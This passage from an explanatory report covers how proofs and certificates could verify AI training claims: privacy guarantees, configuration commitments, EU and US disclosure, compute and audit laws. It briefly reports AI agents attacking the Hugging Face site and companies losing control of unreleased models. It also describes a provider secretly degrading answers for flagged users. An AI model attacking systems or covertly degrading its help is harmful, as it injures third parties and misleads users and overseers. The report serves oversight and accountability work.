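Even a perfect proof that a particular model produced an answer may refer to something other than what the regulator certified. Providers often fine-tune a model after its release, or *quantise* it, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They may route easy requests to a smaller model. They usually add a *system prompt* (instructions that the model reads before the user's text) and *classifiers* that screen for forbidden requests. The table shows which of these changes a proof tied to the certified weights would expose.

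| Change after certification | Does the proof expose it? |
|---|---|
| Further training, or a small set of added weights | Yes |
| Quantisation | Yes, including when it is harmless |
| Another model answers some requests | Yes, if those answers need a proof |
| A different system prompt | Only if the statement fixes the whole prompt |
| A classifier that switches prompts for some users | Only if the statement also covers the switching rule |

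Quantisation is too common for a regulator to simply forbid. With an open model, anyone can repeat the rounding and compare the result. The insurer could prove in zero knowledge that the new commitment contains the rounded version of the certified weights.

Whether the original certificate still applies depends on what it certified. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after quantisation and under any system prompt that doesn't draw on the private data. But as with VaultGemma, the old ε doesn't cover new records used in later fine-tuning, and it wouldn't protect Mary's medical report if the insurer put that into the system prompt. If the certificate was for an error rate, the regulator would have to test the changed model again, because any of these changes could raise the rate.

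Song makes such changes visible by having the provider commit to the whole configuration, including the number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Any change then produces a new public identifier. The insurer's configuration should include every rule that decides which claims go to which model. A regulator who sees a new identifier can ask what changed and repeat the relevant tests.

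### Claude Fable's silent degradation

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much a provider can change without retraining. When Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable, the accompanying document said the terms of service prohibited using it to develop frontier language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the document added that if a classifier detected such use, the system would make Fable's answers worse without telling the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (numbers that shift the model's internal values towards some behaviour) or fine-tuning the model slightly.

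Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this plausibly contradicted Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system to send these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and to show users when it switches.

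A perfect certificate of Fable's training would not have helped the affected users, because the training wasn't what changed. A proof tied to the original weights would have failed for answers produced with steering vectors or extra fine-tuning. It would have exposed a changed prompt only if the statement being proved also specified the prompt. If Anthropic had committed to a configuration that already contained the classifier and its hidden response, every degraded answer could have come with a valid proof. Users would also need to know what the committed rules allow, or trust a regulator who had read them.

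Anthropic had disclosed the policy, so people could object to it. Forethought warns that another company might not disclose such a change, and that a hidden one could target one political party or even one person. An outside auditor's own test questions might never trigger the change, so the auditor would need proofs for real users' requests. Until outsiders can verify this, Forethought wants companies to promise not to use undisclosed interventions, and to publish a "system spec" that covers the model and everything around it. It concedes that such promises offer rather weak protection, but they would give employees a clear standard for reporting violations.

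## What do laws and regulators accept as evidence about training?

Promises like the ones Forethought wants are more credible when a regulator can enforce them. So far, lawmakers and regulators in Europe and the United States mostly ask developers for documents, estimates and audits. Certificates could help developers meet some of the same duties, but what they certify is rarely exactly what the law requires.

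| Duty | What the developer provides | What a certificate could state |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model is anonymous (EU) | Documentation and results of attacks on the model | Training limited each person's effect to a given ε and δ |
| Describe the training data (EU, California) | A public summary in broad categories | These weights came from this committed dataset and no other data |
| Report very large training runs (EU) | The developer's own count of operations | The declared run used this many operations |
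| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois) | An independent auditor's findings | Only the properties that someone chose to prove |

### When is a model anonymous?

If the insurer also did business in Europe, it would want to know whether its claims model counts as personal data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, doesn't cover anonymous information, so an anonymous model would be much easier to sell or share. If the model isn't anonymous, the regulation applies to its weights as well as to the claims files.

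The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting any person's data out of it, directly or through queries, is insignificant (EDPB, 2024). Authorities have to judge each model separately and consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can never qualify as anonymous.

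The opinion names differential privacy as an example of a technique authorities should look for, but no single item on its list of evidence is conclusive. Authorities should also look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, who tested the model and how, and what the tests found. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that test covered. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the protection works, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

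The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) go into more detail but are still a draft. The board adopted them on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if they contain no unique combination of details about one person, nobody can link them to other records about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from them. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis. The inference test matters most for AI models because they seldom contain separate records.

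When nobody can trace how a model led to an inference about a person, the EDPB suggests comparing the released result with what the same process would produce if everything about that person were removed from the original data. The inference relies on the person's data if someone can make it from the first result but not from the second. If it works equally well with both, it comes from knowledge about people in general. A bank that learns from old loans which customers tend to default can therefore apply the lesson to a new applicant without turning the loan data into personal data about him.

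*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that differential privacy limits exactly this difference between A(D) and A(D′), although the guidelines never mention differential privacy. The guarantee matches the guidelines' comparison only if the unit of privacy is a person. D′ leaves out everything about Mary, so a guarantee per claim, or per text sequence as with VaultGemma, is too narrow.

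The EDPB also requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, and treats an attack as successful even if it works against only one person. This rules out a large δ, because a large δ would let the insurer publish some claims in full.

The size of ε is harder to settle. The EDPB says in a footnote that an inference relates to a person if the data lead to a "significantly different" belief about them. An observer who starts out 10% sure that Mary's claim is in the data can become at most 10.9% sure at ε = 0.1, but 45% sure at ε = 2. Few people would call the first change significant, but the second requires a legal judgement about what the observer could do with the knowledge. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value, and none of the US court rulings on the census decided how much noise was right.

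A model can also be legally anonymous without differential privacy. The law considers only the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, so the same data can be anonymous for one company and personal for another. Differential privacy assumes an observer who may know everything except the record being protected. A model that never leaves a locked-down research facility may not need such strict protection. The case for it is stronger when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them when a better attack appears.

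### How much is a passed test worth?

Developers without a formal guarantee must rely on attack tests or on documentation alone. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, requires applicants to fill in a questionnaire before a model may leave its secure environment. Brännvall and colleagues report that attack testing is one of many topics the questionnaire covers.

Passing a membership inference test may mean little. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and a developer runs it on 1,000 training records. It will raise about one false alarm even if nothing leaks. If the model exposes two people and the test catches both, it will typically raise three flags in total. But chance alone would produce three or more flags about 8% of the time, so the developer could truthfully report no significant leakage, even though one exposed person would be enough to fail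 under the EDPB's draft.

Brännvall and colleagues therefore want regulators to treat these tests like laboratory measurements. Testers would first try a method on cases where they know how much leaks, then report the smallest leak it can detect, its bias and its uncertainty. They should be independent of those who decide whether to release the model. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy discuss audits but don't explain how to validate them either.

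The test also has to take place while the training data exist. If the insurer deletes its claims files after training, nobody can produce A(D′) any more, so others can review an archived test report but can't repeat the test. A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof of private training without the files.

### Legal terms as mathematics

Some researchers have tried to close the gap from the other side by turning legal standards into definitions that a proof can meet. The GDPR refers to "singling out" a person, which might seem to mean finding a description that fits exactly one record. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020), Cohen and Nissim explain why this is too simple. In a dataset of 365 random people, the chance that exactly one was born on 15 March is

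365 · (1/365) · (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%

An attacker can therefore often single someone out without seeing any data. Cohen and Nissim count it as a failure only if the published result lets an attacker single someone out much more reliably than by guessing blindly with an equally rare description. They proved that differential privacy prevents such attacks when the records are independent draws from a population. *k-anonymity*, which coarsens records until each looks the same as at least k − 1 others, often fails to prevent them. The 2014 opinion that the EDPB now plans to replace concluded nearly the opposite, that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out while differential privacy may not.

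The US student privacy law, FERPA, restricts the release of information that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify a student with reasonable certainty. In *Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) modeled this standard as a game. An attacker sees the published statistics and tries to guess a private fact about a student, such as a test result. The school passes if the attacker does little better than someone who saw statistics computed without that student's record. They chose the stricter reading where the law was ambiguous, then proved that differential privacy meets the resulting definition.

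Such a proof gives lawyers a sufficient condition for complying with FERPA, so a school that fails the mathematical test may still comply. The definition also doesn't set a number for "hardly better", so someone has to choose one, which is the same problem as the missing value of ε. A court could also decide that the researchers misread the law.

### How much must developers reveal about their data?

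The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its July 2025 template, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets. For scraped web pages, most developers have to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content. According to the Act's preamble, the EU's AI Office should monitor compliance without checking the training data work by work. An author may learn that a developer scraped a website she writes for, but not whether it used her article.

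California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires only coarse disclosure. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the law's 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's summary groups the data across its systems into broad sources, such as public material and information from users, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection.

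AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. An official can easily see that a summary is missing or vague, but would need access to the data to check whether it is true.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is asking the courts to block the law. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a district judge declined to suspend the law. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, when one judge asked where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November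 the court had not published a decision, so the duty still applied.

A certificate could ease this conflict only a little. xAI could commit to its dataset and prove in zero knowledge that the published size matches it, without naming a source. But AB 2013 requires developers to name the sources or owners of their data, and xAI wants to keep those secret. A proof also can't establish that a work is in the public domain, just as near access-freeness can't settle whether an output infringes copyright.

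### Counting operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the system relies mainly on self-reporting. The Commission can also act on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

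A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

VaultGemma has a billion weights and was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold. A model with 100 billion weights would stay below the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁴ operations) but exceed it if trained on 20 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁵). A developer that used 20 trillion tokens could therefore escape the extra duties by leaving a quarter of them out of its count.

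Certificates suit this duty better than they suit most others, because the law requires a number and, given a complete record of the run, random checks easily find large omissions. Any earlier training that produced the starting weights also counts toward the threshold, so the developer would have to prove the amount of that training too.

Limits on computing power could become more important in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal AI centre require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. If the centre limited computing power, it would need evidence that developers were complying.

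### Who checks the developers?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, so two designated organisations could judge the same model differently.

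California's law does not require developers to hire a third-party auditor. The software industry group BSA welcomed August amendments that made this clear and removed a planned state commission and state-set standards, but it still considered the bill premature. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). By contrast, a law signed in Illinois in July requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

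SB 813 also changed how much weight an audit carries in court. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone harmed by the model proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is sensible because a bad model can often have a valid certificate. If a certified model harmed Mary, the developer could point to the audit, and she could reply that it tested something else.

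The law lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Verifiers can also become dependent on a developer without being paid by it. Stan reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack to conduct the inquiry. A less cooperative developer could have refused the credits, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

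At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Congress has three more ambitious proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

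### Certificates or direct access?

In *ZKAP*, the attorney Radoslavov argues for certificates on the grounds that human inspectors can't keep up with complex AI systems that make continuous decisions, and that letting them inspect a model may conflict with laws on trade secrets and personal data. His proposed system would turn measurable duties under the AI Act into equations, so that a regulator could check a short proof in milliseconds. It has no working prototype, and he has applied for patents on the design. The system leaves terms such as "reasonableness" and "proportionality" to human judgement, so its proofs would not cover much of what the law requires.

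In a letter to US senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers (ARI, 2026) say that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. The same objection applies to voluntary certificates, since a developer can choose to prove only the facts that make it look good.

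The choice between a proof and an evaluator inside the company depends largely on whether a regulator can specify in advance what it wants to know. It can do so for a privacy bound or a count of operations, and a proof then gives stronger evidence than an evaluator's impression, without exposing the data. An evaluator can investigate problems the regulator didn't anticipate, such as an undeclared run or a folder of mislabelled claims. But the public has to trust the evaluator's word, and few people have the skills for the job.

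Inspection and proof also work well together. An inspector who visits the insurer can confirm that the claims files are genuine and complete, which no proof can do. If the insurer commits to those files on the same day, it can later prove that its model was trained on the data the inspector saw.

### What a rule would have to fix

A law that simply accepted "a proof of private training" would leave the developer to decide what that means. For the insurer, a usable rule might look like this:

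| The rule must fix | Example for the claims model | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The model in use came from private training at every stage that used policyholders' data | The proof covers only the last stage or an older model |
| Unit | Everything about one policyholder | People with ten claims get far less protection |
| Parameters | ε of at most 1 and δ of at most 10⁻⁹, including trial runs | The insurer reports whichever pair looks best |
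| Assumptions | Independent random batches, a seed that neither side controls, and an approved proof system | The proof is valid but the ε is wrong |
| Auditor | Chosen by the regulator and paid from a levy on all insurers | The insurer picks a lenient auditor |
| Penalty | A fine, and withdrawal of the model until it passes again | A false certificate costs less than an honest one |

The numbers are only examples, and a regulator would have to weigh them against the accuracy lost to the noise. It could tighten them for health data or relax them for a model that never leaves the insurer's servers. It would also need to set a date to review the list of approved proof systems, because quantum computers may break some of them.

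Existing rules are weakest on penalties. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. SB 813 lets the state drop a verifier for misrepresentations, but a developer isn't liable merely for failing to meet a standard. A fine, like the deposits for hired trainers, deters fraud only if it is large enough that cheating loses money on average.
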